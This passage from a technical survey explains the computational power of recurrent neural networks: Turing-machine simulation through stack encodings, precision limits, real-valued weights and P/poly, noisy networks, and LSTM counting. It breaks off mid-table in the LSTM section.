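The finite control of the simulated machine has one neuron for each state. The neuron for the current state is 1 and the others are 0. At every step the control has to apply a rule such as "in state 5, if the top of the first stack is 1 and the second stack is empty, go to state 8 and pop the first stack". With multiplication this would be simple, because a product of bits is 1 only if all the bits are 1. Siegelmann and Sontag get the same result from addition and saturation:

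l₁ · l₂ · … · lₖ = σ(l₁ + l₂ + … + lₖ − k + 1).

For three bits, the argument is their sum minus 2, which is 1 if all three are 1 and at most 0 otherwise. If a bit has to be 0, the sum uses 1 minus that bit instead. One neuron can therefore detect one combination of state and stack readings. Each stack has three possible readings (empty, 0 on top, 1 on top), so with two stacks there are nine detectors for every state. The neuron for a new state adds the outputs of the detectors for the combinations that lead to it.

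The control must also choose what happens to each stack, which means multiplying a bit b by a fraction q. Here the formula is

b · q = σ(q + b − 1).

If b is 1, the neuron outputs q. If b is 0, the argument is q − 1, which is never positive, so the neuron outputs 0. For each stack, the network computes the values that would result from leaving it alone, pushing 0, pushing 1 and popping. Each of these four values has its own bit b, and the detectors set exactly one of the bits to 1, so the four outputs sum to the correct new stack.

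For the stack 1, 0, 1, the four values are 0.859375, 0.46484375, 0.96484375 and 0.4375. If the rule requires a pop, the network subtracts 1 from the arguments of the first three neurons, so they return 0 and the sum is 0.4375.

In the 1992 network, one step of the machine takes four updates. The network reads the stacks, then computes the detectors, then computes the new states and the four values for each stack, and finally adds up the values. Four extra neurons count to four so that the network ignores the output neuron during the updates in between. If the machine takes T steps on an input of length n, the network takes 4T + O(n) updates.

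The O(n) term is the time spent reading the input and writing the output. The input arrives one bit at a time on one line, while a second line carries a 1 as long as there is input. One neuron uses the formula above to push each new bit onto a number. When the second line drops to 0, other neurons pass the finished number to the first stack and start the simulation.

The weights stay short even though the activations need more and more digits. Siegelmann notes that weights that are fractions with denominators up to 4 and numerators between −4 and 8 are enough for a simulation in linear time.

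### Network size and speed

A universal Turing machine reads a description of another machine and its input, then does what that machine would do. A network that simulates a universal machine can therefore compute everything that any Turing machine can, with one fixed set of weights. The 1991 construction needed fewer than 100,000 neurons for this. The 1992 construction takes 12s + 50 neurons, where s is the number of control states. Siegelmann and Sontag estimated that a universal machine with two stacks needs 84 states, which gives 1,058 neurons, a figure they called very conservative.

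The journal version, *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1995), reduced the number of neurons to 886. Pascal Koiran, Michel Cosnard and Max Garzon used 96, and *Optimal simulation of automata by neural nets* (Indyk, 1995) used 25.

Few of these neurons need long numbers. Merrill describes work by Jiří Šíma on networks in which most neurons output only 0 or 1 and the rest have rational values. Adding rational neurons makes such a network more powerful until it has three, which are enough to simulate a Turing machine.

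The 1995 paper also proved that a network can simulate a machine in real time, with one update per machine step once the input is loaded. Siegelmann's thesis contains both this construction and the network of 886 neurons, which takes two updates per step. The 886-neuron network keeps the four values of each stack, and their readings, in separate neurons, so it doesn't need a separate update to add up the values. The version with one update per step allows for up to 625 detectors per control state instead of nine, and it needs wider gaps between stack values. With two stacks, it uses base 40, with the digit 31 for a 0 and 39 for a 1. Each symbol then takes about 5.3 bits instead of 2, and since 31/40 has no finite binary expansion, a binary float has to round it at the first push.

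A Turing machine can in turn simulate a rational-weight network with at most a polynomial slowdown. Networks with rational weights that run for polynomial time therefore recognise exactly the languages in P. With no time limit, they can compute whatever a Turing machine can, so no algorithm can determine for every such network whether a particular neuron ever reaches the value 1, or whether the network ever settles into a fixed state. Both questions are decidable if all neurons have sharp thresholds, because the network then has finitely many states.

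### Smooth activation functions

The construction depends on the flat parts of the saturated-linear function σ. If a bit is slightly off, say 1.02 or −0.01, σ restores it to exactly 1 or 0. The logistic sigmoid and similar functions are never flat, so even an AND of two exact bits gives slightly different answers for the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1). These errors spread to every neuron, including the ones that hold the memory.

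Kilian and Siegelmann (1996), in *The Dynamic Universality of Sigmoidal Neural Networks*, proved that networks with the activation function 2/(1 + e⁻ˣ) − 1 can still simulate every Turing machine. They stored the memory in the timing of events, using an "alarm clock machine" with a fixed number of clocks that each go off at regular intervals. A clock can store the number 7, for example, by going off seven time units after a reference clock. When clocks go off, the finite control runs for a few steps, in which it can delay a clock or lengthen its period. It then returns to a resting state and keeps no memory of its own until the next alarm.

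The network implements each clock with two counters that run up and down in turn. It stores a counter's value v as an activation close to B⁻ᵛ, for a constant B greater than 2, so it counts up by dividing by B and down by multiplying by B. It can do this with small errors because the sigmoid is almost a straight line near zero. Other neurons feed their own output back to themselves with a large weight, so they settle at one of two stable values, close to −1 and 1. These neurons store the direction in which each counter is running while the control is at rest. Kilian and Siegelmann chose the constants so that the errors in a counter add up to less than 1% of its value in each cycle.

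This simulation is much less efficient than the one with the saturated-linear function. A machine that runs for T steps can take the network 2^O(T) updates, because the proof uses counters again. The simulation also needs precision that grows with the computation. To update a counter, the network adds the counter's tiny activation to a number of ordinary size. With B = 4, a count of 30 is represented by an activation of about 10⁻¹⁸, and adding that to 1 leaves a double-precision float unchanged. Kilian and Siegelmann call their construction exquisitely sensitive to noise and rounding, and point out that no number of bits fixed in advance is enough to emulate such networks. Some of their weights are solutions of a transcendental equation, although they conjecture that rational weights would also work.

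### The cost in bits

In the base-4 encoding, each symbol on a stack takes two bits, so an input of 1,000 bits takes up 2,000 bits of one activation before the simulation starts. Each machine step adds at most one symbol to a stack, so after T steps on an input of n bits, no stack needs more than 2(n + T) bits. Since T can be arbitrarily large, the simulation belongs to the unbounded rational regime.

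A hardware float can hold only a short stack:

| Format | Significant bits | Symbols in one stack |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | about 4 |
| float32 | 24 | about 12 |
| float64 | 53 | about 26 |

The next push needs two more bits than the format has, so the hardware rounds off the last digits, which belong to the oldest symbols. Suppose a bfloat16 stack holds 1, 0, 1, 0 from the top down and the network pushes a 1. The exact result is 0.33131 in base 4, or 0.1111011101 in binary. Rounding to eight bits removes the final 01, and the stack becomes 1, 1, 0, 1. The 0 at the bottom is lost, so the stack will be empty one pop too early.

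Rounding does more damage if the bottom symbol is a 1. Suppose the stack is 1, 0, 1, 1 and the network pushes another 1. The exact result is 0.33133, which rounds up to 0.3320, or 0.96875 in decimal. The digits 2 and 0 should never occur. The first three bits are still read correctly as 1, 1, 0, but after three pops q is exactly 1. The top bit is then σ(4 − 2) = 1, and a pop gives 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, so q never changes again. The network keeps reading 1s from a stack that should have been empty after two more pops. If the simulated machine keeps moving until it reaches the end of its tape, it runs forever.

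Using more neurons raises the limit but doesn't remove it, because the number of neurons is fixed before the input arrives and the tape can grow without limit. Ten float32 activations, for example, can hold about 120 symbols. Other designs use low-precision activations and attach an external stack that can grow.

### Unbounded precision and unbounded running time

The simulation assumes that activations can have any number of digits and that the network can run for any number of updates after the last input symbol. Merrill stresses that the "linear time" in the theorem is linear in the running time of the simulated machine, which may far exceed the input's length. The following table shows what each idealisation contributes in a network with rational weights.

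| | One update per input symbol | Unlimited updates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of bits | regular languages | regular languages |
| Unbounded precision | some non-regular languages, all of them decidable | every language a Turing machine can recognise |

The regular languages are those that finite automata recognise. With a fixed number of bits, the network has finitely many states, and once the input ends, each state determines the next. The state at the end of the input therefore determines whether the network will eventually accept. A finite automaton can give the same answer as soon as the input ends, so extra time after the input does not let the network recognise any non-regular language.

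Integer weights have the same effect as fixed precision, even if the activations can take any value. All neurons start at 0 and the inputs are 0 or 1, so the argument of σ is always a whole number, which σ maps to 0 or 1. A network of N neurons therefore has at most 2ᴺ states. Siegelmann proves that these networks recognise exactly the regular languages, and gives a network of 3m + 2 neurons for any automaton with m states. A single weight of ½ can remove this limit on the number of states, as in the one-neuron example that collects its input as binary digits. Allowing real weights instead of only rational ones increases the power further, beyond that of any Turing machine.

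A network with unbounded precision but only one update per symbol can still use its stacks while it reads the input. It can push each opening bracket and compare each closing bracket with the top of the stack, so it can check whether brackets of two kinds are balanced, which a counter machine cannot do. But it is no longer equivalent to a Turing machine, because it must answer after n updates on an input of n symbols, and a simulated program may need more steps than that to halt.

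There are also decidable languages that a recurrent network with one update per symbol cannot recognise, however many digits its activations have. The denominators of the activations grow by at most a constant factor with each update, so after n updates every activation has O(n) bits. A Turing machine with several tapes can carry out one update on numbers of this length in O(n) steps, and all n updates in O(n²). By the time hierarchy theorem, Turing machines can decide more languages when they have sufficiently more time. In particular, some languages can be decided in about n³ steps but not in O(n²), so the network cannot recognise them.

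## One real-valued weight that answers uncomputable questions

The stack encoding also works for an infinite stack. If the bits a₁, a₂, a₃, … never end, the sum of all (2aᵢ + 1)/4ⁱ is still a number between ⅓ and 1, and the formulas for reading and popping still work. A recurrent network cannot build such a number from a finite input, but it can have one as a weight from the start.

### A list of answers

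Number the Turing machines 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let hᵢ be 1 if machine i eventually stops when it starts on an empty tape, and 0 if it runs forever. Take the weight

r = (2h₁ + 1)/4 + (2h₂ + 1)/4² + (2h₃ + 1)/4³ + …

The input is a string of n ones. The network copies r into a stack neuron, pops one digit for every symbol after the first, and reads the top of the stack when the input ends. If the answers begin 1, 0, 1, 1, then r begins 0.3133 in base 4. On the input 111, two pops leave a number that begins 0.33, so the top bit is 1 and machine 3 halts.

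This small network takes linear time to recognise the undecidable unary language from the discussion of circuits. It never runs any of the machines, because the weight already contains the answers, which no algorithm can compute.

A weight of this kind exists for every language. Its i-th digit records whether the i-th binary string belongs to the language, with strings sorted by length and then alphabetically. Writing a 1 in front of a string gives its position in this order as a binary number. For example, 01 becomes 101, which is 5, and 01 is the fifth string, after the empty string, 0, 1 and 00. The network counts down from that number and pops one digit at each count. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cabessa and Strozecki, 2023) uses this encoding to show that networks with real weights can decide any language in exponential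 time. A string of 20 symbols takes about one to two million pops, and one of 50 takes more than 10¹⁵.

Yang's lecture slides *Turing Machines and RNNs* give a variant that stores the strings of the language themselves, in order of length and with a separator between them. The network compares its input with each stored string in turn. It accepts if it finds a match and rejects once the stored strings are longer than the input.

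### A circuit for every input length

Both lists are slow to search because there are 2ⁿ binary strings of length n. Many languages have a much shorter description at each length, namely a circuit. Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, therefore put a whole circuit family into the weight. Their code uses only even digits:

| Digits | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 8 | a new circuit begins |
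| 6 | a new level of gates begins |
| 0 | a new gate begins |
| 42, 44 or 22 | the gate is an AND, an OR or a NOT |
| 4 or 2, once for each gate or input on the level below | the gate does (4) or does not (2) receive that value |

A circuit for PARITY on two bits can test whether at least one bit is 1 but not both. Its first level has an OR gate and an AND gate, each with both inputs. The second level passes on the result of the OR gate, through an AND gate with a single input, and negates the result of the AND gate. The third level combines the two with an AND gate. The code is

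6 04444 04244 6 04242 02224 6 04244

where 02224, for instance, is a NOT gate (22) that ignores the first gate below it (2) and receives the second (4).

Siegelmann and Sontag put an 8 in front of each code, join the codes for lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on into one infinite sequence of digits, and read that sequence as a number in base 9. They write each circuit backwards because the network reverses the digits when it copies them out.

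The missing odd digits leave gaps, as in the base-4 stacks. A number whose first digit is 4 lies between 4/9 and 5/9, and no valid number lies between 5/9 and 6/9. The network can therefore use continuous functions to remove the first digit of a number q and to read it:

shift(q) = σ(9q) − σ(9q − 1) + σ(9q − 2) − … + σ(9q − 8)

digit(q) = 2 · (σ(9q − 1) + σ(9q − 3) + σ(9q − 5) + σ(9q − 7))

Let q be 0.46 in base 9, or about 0.519 in decimal. Then 9q is about 4.667. In the first formula, the first four terms are 1 and cancel in pairs, the fifth is 0.667, and the rest are 0. The result, 0.667, is 0.6 in base 9. In the second formula, two terms are 1 and two are 0, so the digit is 4. If the first digit were odd, the 1s in the first formula would not cancel.

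On an input of length n, the network works as follows:

1. It stores the input in one neuron and the input's length, as a string of n ones, in another.
2. A retrieval subnetwork loads the weight and shifts out one digit every two updates. Whenever an 8 comes out, it removes a one from the stored length.
3. When no ones are left, it pushes the digits that follow onto a new number until the next 8 appears. That number now contains the circuit for length n.
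4. Another subnetwork evaluates this circuit on the stored input by simulating a Turing machine with three tapes.

Siegelmann and Sontag say the retrieval subnetwork has 16 neurons, though their equations, numbered from 0 to 16, list 17. The whole network has about 1,000 neurons. All its weights are rational except the one that encodes the circuits, and only that weight changes from one language to another.

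The running time depends on the size of the circuits. If the circuit for inputs of length n has S(n) gates, its code can take on the order of S(n)² digits, because each gate's description lists the whole level below it. The network also has to shift past the circuits for all shorter lengths, so it needs O(n · S(n)²) updates, or O(n⁵) for circuits with n² gates. Every language in P/poly has circuits of polynomial size, so the network recognises it in polynomial time. All languages have circuits of exponential size, so exponential time is always enough, and Siegelmann and Sontag note that most languages require it.

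### Running time limits the usable digits

Siegelmann and Sontag also proved the converse, that a network running in polynomial time can recognise only languages in P/poly. Their proof uses a lemma that only the first O(T) bits of the weights and activations can affect the output in T updates. They compare the exact network with a copy that truncates every number after q bits, and they bound the difference between the two.

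Let the network have N neurons and M input lines. A neuron then adds up at most L = N + M + 1 terms, including its bias. Let W be the largest absolute value of any weight, plus 1. Cutting a number off after q binary places changes it by at most δ = 2^(−q). Let εₜ be the largest difference between a neuron in the exact network and the same neuron in the copy after t updates, so ε₀ = 0. In each update, errors enter in three ways:

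- The activations from the previous update are off by at most εₜ₋₁. The weights multiply these errors, which add up to at most LW · εₜ₋₁.
- Each of the L weights is off by at most δ and multiplies a value of at most 1, which adds at most Lδ.
- The copy cuts off the new activation, which adds at most δ.

The saturated-linear function does not enlarge any of this, since the difference between σ(a) and σ(b) is never greater than the difference between a and b. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz property. The result is the recursion

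εₜ ≤ LW · εₜ₋₁ + (L + 1)δ,

and applying it t times gives

εₜ ≤ (LW)ᵗ · (L + 1)δ.

The exact output is always 0 or 1, so the copy can correct any error smaller than ¼. It replaces the output neuron σ(f) with σ(2f − ½), which is 0 for all f up to ¼ and 1 for all f from ¾ upwards. It is therefore enough that (LW)ᵀ · (L + 1) · 2^(−q) is less than ¼, or

q > T log(LW) + log(L + 1) + 2.

L and W are fixed for a given network, so q grows only in proportion to T.

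Suppose a network has five neurons, two input lines and weights between −3 and 3. Then L = 8, W = 4 and LW = 32. The error is at most 9δ after one update, 297δ after two and 9,513δ after three. This bound grows about 32-fold per update, so each update requires about five more bits of precision. For 100 updates, 506 bits are enough, because the error is then at most 32¹⁰⁰ · 9 · 2^(−506) = 9/64, or about 0.14. For 1,000 updates, 5,006 bits are enough.

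This is a worst-case bound, and some networks lose precision more slowly. In the halting example, each pop multiplies an error by 4 and so loses two bits of precision. If we cut r off after 2n bits, the network still answers correctly for the first n machines.

The lemma allows a Turing machine with advice to simulate a network. For inputs of length n, the advice consists of the first O(T(n)) bits of the weights, where T(n) is the network's running time. The machine computes the network's updates one by one, which takes O(T(n)³) steps in the version of Cabessa and Strozecki. If T(n) is polynomial, the advice length and the machine's running time are also polynomial, so the language the network recognises is in P/poly. Together with the circuit construction, this shows that networks with real weights recognise exactly P/poly in polynomial time.

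Siegelmann and Sontag extended the upper bound to neurons that multiply activations together and to many other bounded activation functions. They also proposed a thesis, modelled on Church's thesis about Turing machines, that no reasonable analog computer is more powerful than these networks, apart from a polynomial speed-up.

Costa and Leong (2013), in *The ARNN model relativises P = NP and P ≠ NP*, conclude that a polynomial-time network with the logistic sigmoid can use only logarithmically many bits of a real weight. They reason that reading n bits through the sigmoid means inverting it, and that this takes exponential time. But the inverse of the sigmoid is a logarithm, and standard algorithms compute logarithms to n bits in polynomial time, so this argument does not establish the limit.

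The lemma implies that a network that runs for polynomial time can use only polynomially many digits of its weight, so a rational weight would work just as well for any one input length. The weight needs infinitely many digits only because the same weight has to work for every input length.

Polynomial time also limits which uncomputable questions the network can answer. The unary language has only one question of each length. In the usual form of the halting problem, the input is a machine's description in binary, so there are up to 2ⁿ questions of length n, and no polynomial-time network can answer them all. If one could, such networks could recognise every decidable language. To find out whether a string x is in the language, one would write a program that halts exactly if it is, and ask the network whether that program halts. But Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann (1997) point out in *Computational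 Power of Neural Networks* that some decidable languages are not in P/poly.

These networks can decide a language that no Turing machine can decide, and do so in linear time, but Siegelmann and Sontag think it unlikely that they can solve NP-hard problems, such as those in scheduling and routing, in polynomial time. If they could, the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of ever larger complexity classes above NP, would collapse to its second level, which most complexity theorists do not expect.

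### How much information a weight adds

A weight's computational power depends on how much information its digits contain beyond what a short program could produce. Although π has infinitely many digits, a network with the weight π recognises only languages in P in polynomial time, because a Turing machine can compute the digits as it needs them.

Balcázar and colleagues measured the complexity of a weight with a form of Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Their version also limits the program's running time. A weight has complexity f if, for all large enough n, an algorithm can recover the weight's first n bits in polynomial time from n and the first f(n) bits of some other sequence. They proved that polynomial-time networks whose weights have complexity f recognise the languages that a polynomial-time Turing machine can decide with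 about f(n) bits of advice. The advice for each input length must be the beginning of the advice for all greater lengths, since it all comes from the same weight.

| Information in the first n bits | Example of a weight | Languages that networks with such weights recognise in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| constant | any rational number, √2, π | P |
| of order log n | arbitrary bits at places 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 elsewhere | P/log (advice of logarithmic length) |
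| up to n | bits from tossing a coin | P/poly |

There are infinitely many levels between P and P/poly. For example, networks with weights of complexity (log n)² recognize more languages than networks with weights of complexity log n, and those with weights of complexity (log n)³ recognize still more. Balcázar and colleagues proved this with sequences that no program can compress. Cabessa and Strozecki replaced their proof with a counting argument.

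Suppose a machine gets three bits of advice for inputs of length n. There are eight possible advice strings, so the machine can produce at most eight patterns of answers at that length. Four input strings allow 16 patterns, so the machine cannot produce at least one of them. We can then define a language that, at length n, follows a pattern that machine number n cannot produce. No machine with three bits of advice decides this language, but a machine with four bits can, because the four bits can list the answers. If the advice has to come from a single weight, one more bit is not enough for this proof, and the length of the longer advice must eventually exceed every constant multiple of the length of the shorter advice.

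Cabessa and Strozecki also cover networks in which one weight can switch between 0 and 1 according to a fixed infinite schedule, while all others stay rational and constant. The network pushes the successive values of this weight onto a stack and uses them as advice, so it again recognises exactly P/poly in polynomial time. An arbitrary infinite schedule provides as much outside information as an arbitrary real number. The changing weight needs only one bit of precision, but the activations still need many digits to store the information.

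The answers to the halting problem contain little information. The number of the first 1,000 machines that halt takes only 10 bits to write, and it is enough to determine which ones halt. If all 1,000 run in parallel until that many have stopped, the rest will never stop. Balcázar and colleagues note that the halting sequence therefore has only logarithmic complexity if the program has unlimited time. But no computable function bounds how long the last halting machine takes to stop, so a polynomial-time network cannot use this method.

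Their paper also proves that networks with computable weights, meaning weights whose digits some algorithm can produce, recognise exactly the decidable languages in P/poly when limited to polynomial time. A computable weight can never make a network recognise an undecidable language, but it can still be useful because its digits can contain the results of computations that would take a Turing machine exponential time.

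### A coin with a real-valued bias

A network can also get outside information from a probability. *Stochastic Analog Networks and Computational Complexity* (Siegelmann, 1999) studies networks with rational weights and a coin that comes up 1 with probability p, where p can be any real number between 0 and 1. The neurons receive only the 0s and 1s, so the network has to estimate p from the share of 1s.

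By Chebyshev's inequality, after z tosses this share is within √(c/z) of p, except with probability at most 1/(4c). Each further bit of p therefore takes four times as many tosses, so the network can determine only about log T bits in T steps. For a failure probability of at most 1 in 40 (c = 10), estimating p to 10 binary places takes about 10 million tosses, and estimating it to 20 places takes about 11 trillion.

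The later bits of p cannot affect the answer in any other way either. Cabessa and Strozecki prove this by comparing a coin with bias p to one whose bias is p cut off after log(10T) bits. The constants here are slightly more cautious than theirs. The cut changes p by at most 1/(10T). If the same random numbers drive both coins, they differ on any given toss with probability at most 1/(10T), and they differ at least once in T tosses with probability at most 1/10. A network that was right with probability ⅔ is therefore still right with probability at least 17/30. That is more than half, so repeating the computation and taking the majority answer makes it as reliable as before. For T = 1,000, 14 bits of p are enough.

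BPP is the class of languages that a Turing machine with a fair coin can decide in polynomial time with an error probability of at most ⅓. Siegelmann showed that rational networks with coins whose probability of heads can be any real number between 0 and 1 recognise exactly BPP/log*. This class extends BPP with advice of logarithmic length, and the asterisk means that each advice string is a prefix of every longer one.

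This class also contains undecidable languages, such as the set of strings of 2ⁱ ones for which machine i halts. A network needs a number of tosses exponential in i to read the i-th answer from the coin, but the input's length is also exponential in i, so the time is polynomial in that length. If p is rational, the network recognises only languages in BPP, all of which are decidable.

Siegelmann compares networks with and without coins in polynomial time:

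| Weights | Without coins | With coins of any real probability |
|---|---|---|
| Integer | regular languages | regular languages |
| Rational | P | BPP/log* |
| Real | P/poly | P/poly |

The coins add power because the rest of the network still works exactly, whereas noise in the activations themselves takes power away.

### The dispute over computation beyond Turing machines

In 1995, Siegelmann presented the real-weight result in *Science* under the title "Computation Beyond the Turing Limit". The article started a debate about whether these networks really compute something that Turing machines cannot, although nobody disputes the theorems.

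Siegelmann and Sontag defend real weights as a model of physical quantities. They argue that a resistance, a capacitance or the stiffness of a spring has an exact value, which affects how a system behaves even if nobody can measure or compute it exactly. They acknowledge that rational values would produce the same behaviour over any finite period, but hold that the long-term behaviour depends on the true values. They consider this use of real numbers a basic feature of analog computation. Siegelmann kept to this position, and in *Neural and Super-Turing Computing* (2003) described the approach as a natural model of neural computing. *Super-Turing Computation*, a web page from Siegelmann's research group, adds that the real number doesn't have to be a weight and gives the biased coin as an example.

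Siegelmann and Sontag also claim that their networks are mildly robust. For every running time T, a small enough error in the weights, the activation function or the updates does not affect the computation up to time T. This follows from the recursion above, which also shows that the guaranteed tolerance shrinks exponentially with T. For the five-neuron network and 100 updates, the calculation allows an error of 2^(−506), or about 10^(−152), and no measurement in physics is nearly that accurate. Siegelmann and Sontag say that their work may be irrelevant to human cognition, since many researchers regard neurons as low-precision devices. Alternatively, they suggest, limited precision may affect only what an observer can find out.

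The best-known critic is the logician Martin Davis, who wrote *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004). Hypercomputation means computing what no Turing machine can. In a passage that Costa and Leong quote, Davis objects that the non-computability Siegelmann gets out of the networks is "nothing more than the non-computability she has built into them". The halting network is an example, because writing down the first n digits of its weight requires already knowing which of the first n machines halt.

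Costa and Leong made this objection precise. They treat the weight as an oracle that a Turing machine can consult. The oracle for a weight r determines whether a given string of digits is the beginning of r. Costa and Leong proved that a network with the weight r and a Turing machine with this oracle can simulate each other with at most a polynomial slowdown. The network therefore has no advantage over a Turing machine that has access to the same digits. They also proved that P = NP if and only if, for every weight r, guessing adds no power to polynomial-time networks with that weight. Oracles in general can change the answer to such questions, so real weights act as a restricted kind of oracle.

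Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem implies that if a physical system followed these equations exactly and one of its constants encoded the right uncomputable number, no Turing machine could predict its behaviour on all inputs. Neither the theorem nor Davis's objection settles whether such a system exists. Costa and Leong accept that a system with real-valued parameters might behave in ways no Turing machine can simulate, but deny that anyone could set those parameters to solve a chosen problem.

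Davis's objection does defeat the idea that these networks could find answers nobody has. Balcázar and colleagues' result on computable weights supports the objection, since weights that an algorithm can produce lead only to decidable languages. No experiment could confirm that a device had gone beyond Turing machines, because by the lemma, for any finite number of finite runs, some network with rational weights would have given the same outputs.

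A constant of nature might be uncomputable even if nobody had encoded answers in it. A real number chosen at random is uncomputable with probability 1, and a network with that number as a weight can recognise an undecidable language, such as the unary language defined by the number's own digits. But Gerald Sacks proved in the 1960s that, for any particular undecidable problem, such as the halting problem, a random real number has probability 0 of letting a Turing machine solve it.

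## What noise and rounding leave of a recurrent network's power

Stacks stored in one neuron and uncomputable weights depend on digits far after the radix point, which rounding removes. A network of k neurons with p bits each has at most 2ᵏᵖ states (64 for three neurons with two bits each). It is therefore a finite automaton and can recognise only regular languages, even if its weights are exact real numbers.

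A recurrent network with finite precision can also recognise every regular language. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves this for ReLU networks that have one neuron for each pair of an automaton state q and a symbol s. The neuron is 1 if the automaton was in state q and then read s, and 0 otherwise. It computes max(0, A + B − 1), where A is the sum of the neurons for all pairs that lead to q, and B is 1 if the current symbol is s and 0 otherwise. PARITY has two states and two symbols, so four neurons are enough, and each holds a single bit.

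### Noise of limited size

Unlike rounding, noise can make the same state and symbol lead to different next states. The activations also remain real numbers, so the counting argument does not apply. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, studied networks that always give the correct output even when noise moves the state by up to a fixed distance. The states of such a network must form separate regions that match the states of the smallest automaton for the task.

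Casey also claimed that these networks recognise only regular languages. The claim is true, but Casey's proof wrongly assumed that a closed, bounded set can contain only finitely many separate regions. *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations* (Maass and Orponen, 1998) gave the first valid proof. Its conference version refutes Casey's assumption with an infinite sequence of separate intervals between 0 and 1, namely 1/3 to 1/2, 1/5 to 1/4, 1/7 to 1/6 and so on.

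The noise gives the regions a minimum size, which Casey's argument lacked. Suppose the network is a single neuron with values between 0 and 1, and the noise spreads each new value evenly over an interval of length 0.1. After any nonempty input string, the possible values cover a length of at least 0.1. If two strings need different answers after some common continuation, their possible values cannot overlap, or the network would sometimes be wrong. At most ten such sets fit between 0 and 1, so an automaton with eleven states can do the same job (the extra state is for the start, before any noise).

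This argument requires an output that is always correct, which is impossible under Gaussian noise because every state can then occur after every input. Maass and Orponen therefore require only that the output is correct with probability at least ½ + ρ, for some ρ > 0. They assume that the state space is bounded and that the noise has a probability density that doesn't change too abruptly, except at a limited number of boundaries. Their proof looks at the probability distribution over states after each string:

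1. Noise has just blurred this distribution, so its density varies no faster than that of the noise.
2. Up to a small error, there are only finitely many densities of this kind on a bounded space.
3. If two strings lead to almost the same density, then any common continuation leads to almost the same probability of acceptance. The gap between acceptance and rejection is 2ρ, so the network must accept both strings or reject both.

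The language therefore divides all strings into finitely many classes, so a finite automaton recognises it. The theorem holds for arbitrarily weak noise, any real weights and unlimited running time, so a weight that encodes the halting problem does not help under noise. Maass and Orponen also prove that noise makes the VC dimension of recurrent sigmoid networks finite, with a bound that does not depend on how long the network runs.

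Noise limits how many symbols a base-4 stack can reliably hold. Two stacks that differ only in their seventh symbol have values 2/4⁷, or about 0.00012, apart, so noise that can move each value by 0.0001 can make them identical. Noise a quarter as strong would save only one more symbol. Every update adds new noise, so the network cannot protect a deep stack by leaving it alone, and popping a symbol multiplies the existing error by 4.

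Noise does much less damage when each neuron stores a single bit. Maass and Orponen show that for every regular language, there is a network that recognises it without error as long as the noise stays below some fixed size. The saturated-linear function can restore each bit before the next error, and the logistic sigmoid can at least push it back close to 0 or 1. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a web page on recurrent networks and automata, reports a proof by Jiří Šíma that sigmoid networks can stably simulate any network of threshold neurons on inputs of any length.

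### Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise has no maximum size, which limits what a recurrent network can recognise even if large errors are extremely rare. Maass and Sontag (1999), in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions*, proved that recurrent networks with such noise cannot recognise some regular languages, such as the set of binary strings that begin with 0. An automaton for this language only has to remember the first symbol, but a noisy network may lose that bit at any later step.

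The proof uses a constant c > 0 such that, whatever the current state and symbol, noise has a probability of at least c of replacing the next state with a random one that does not depend on the past. The probability that this has not happened in r steps is at most (1 − c)ʳ, so the symbols before the last r can change the probability of acceptance by at most that much. If the network is right with probability ½ + ε, the probability of acceptance differs by 2ε between strings it should accept and strings it should reject. Once (1 − c)ʳ is smaller than 2ε, the earlier symbols cannot affect the answer.

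Whether a string of at least r symbols belongs to the language depends only on its last r symbols, and the language can include any of the finitely many shorter strings. Michael Rabin had found the same class in 1963 for probabilistic automata in which every transition has a positive probability. The class contains the language of strings that end with 0, but not PARITY, which depends on every symbol. Maass and Sontag also show that networks can recognise every language in this class by passing the last few symbols through a chain of layers with large weights. The noise enters before the activation function, so large weights make it relatively weak, and errors can occur only over the chain's fixed length.

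The bound on r can be very large. If c is one in a million and the network has to be right 90% of the time, the bound gives r ≈ 223,000. A noisy network may therefore retain its first symbol for a long time, and the theorem rules out only a network that works for strings of every length.

### How an LSTM counts

A recurrent network of ten neurons with 32-bit floats has up to 2³²⁰ states, or about 10⁹⁶. It is a finite automaton, but calling it one is not very informative, because an automaton of that size could imitate a counter or a stack on any input it will ever receive. In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) found that some recurrent architectures can count with finite precision and one update per symbol, while others cannot.

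The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network that keeps its memory in cells. Each cell has the update

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · uₜ

where the gates fₜ and iₜ are outputs of a logistic sigmoid, and the proposed change uₜ is the output of a tanh, which lies between −1 and 1. The network computes all three from the current symbol and its previous output. With large weights they come close to their extreme values, and the cell becomes a counter:

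| Operation | fₜ | iₜ | uₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subtract 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Leave unchanged | 1 | 0 | any value |
| Reset to 0 | 0 | 0 | any value |

The GRU (gated recurrent unit) also has gates, but its update is hₜ = zₜ · hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) · uₜ. This is a weighted average of two numbers between −1 and 1, so the state never leaves that range. A GRU can count by halving a number at each symbol, but a 32-bit float that starts at 1 becomes 0 after at most 150 halvings, and the GRU has no operation that doubles the number again. The state of a simple recurrent network with tanh activations has the same range. With ReLU activations, the state has no upper limit and the network can count, using one neuron for additions and another for subtractions, although such networks are hard to train.

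A simple recurrent network might instead store a count in binary, with one digit per neuron. Weiss and colleagues prove that a single layer cannot do this with three or more digits if one symbol has to raise the count and another has to lower it. Switching from the "down" symbol to the "up" symbol changes each neuron's sum before the tanh by a fixed amount, whatever the state. From 1, counting up gives 010 and counting down gives 000, so this amount must be positive for the middle digit. From 3, the results are 100 and 010, so it must be negative, which contradicts the first case. The network can still count to a fixed limit as any automaton can, with separate neurons for each count, but this takes many more neurons.

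To test this, Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten hidden units on two languages. The language aⁿbⁿ contains the strings with n a's followed by n b's, and aⁿbⁿcⁿ adds n c's.

| Language and longest training strings | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
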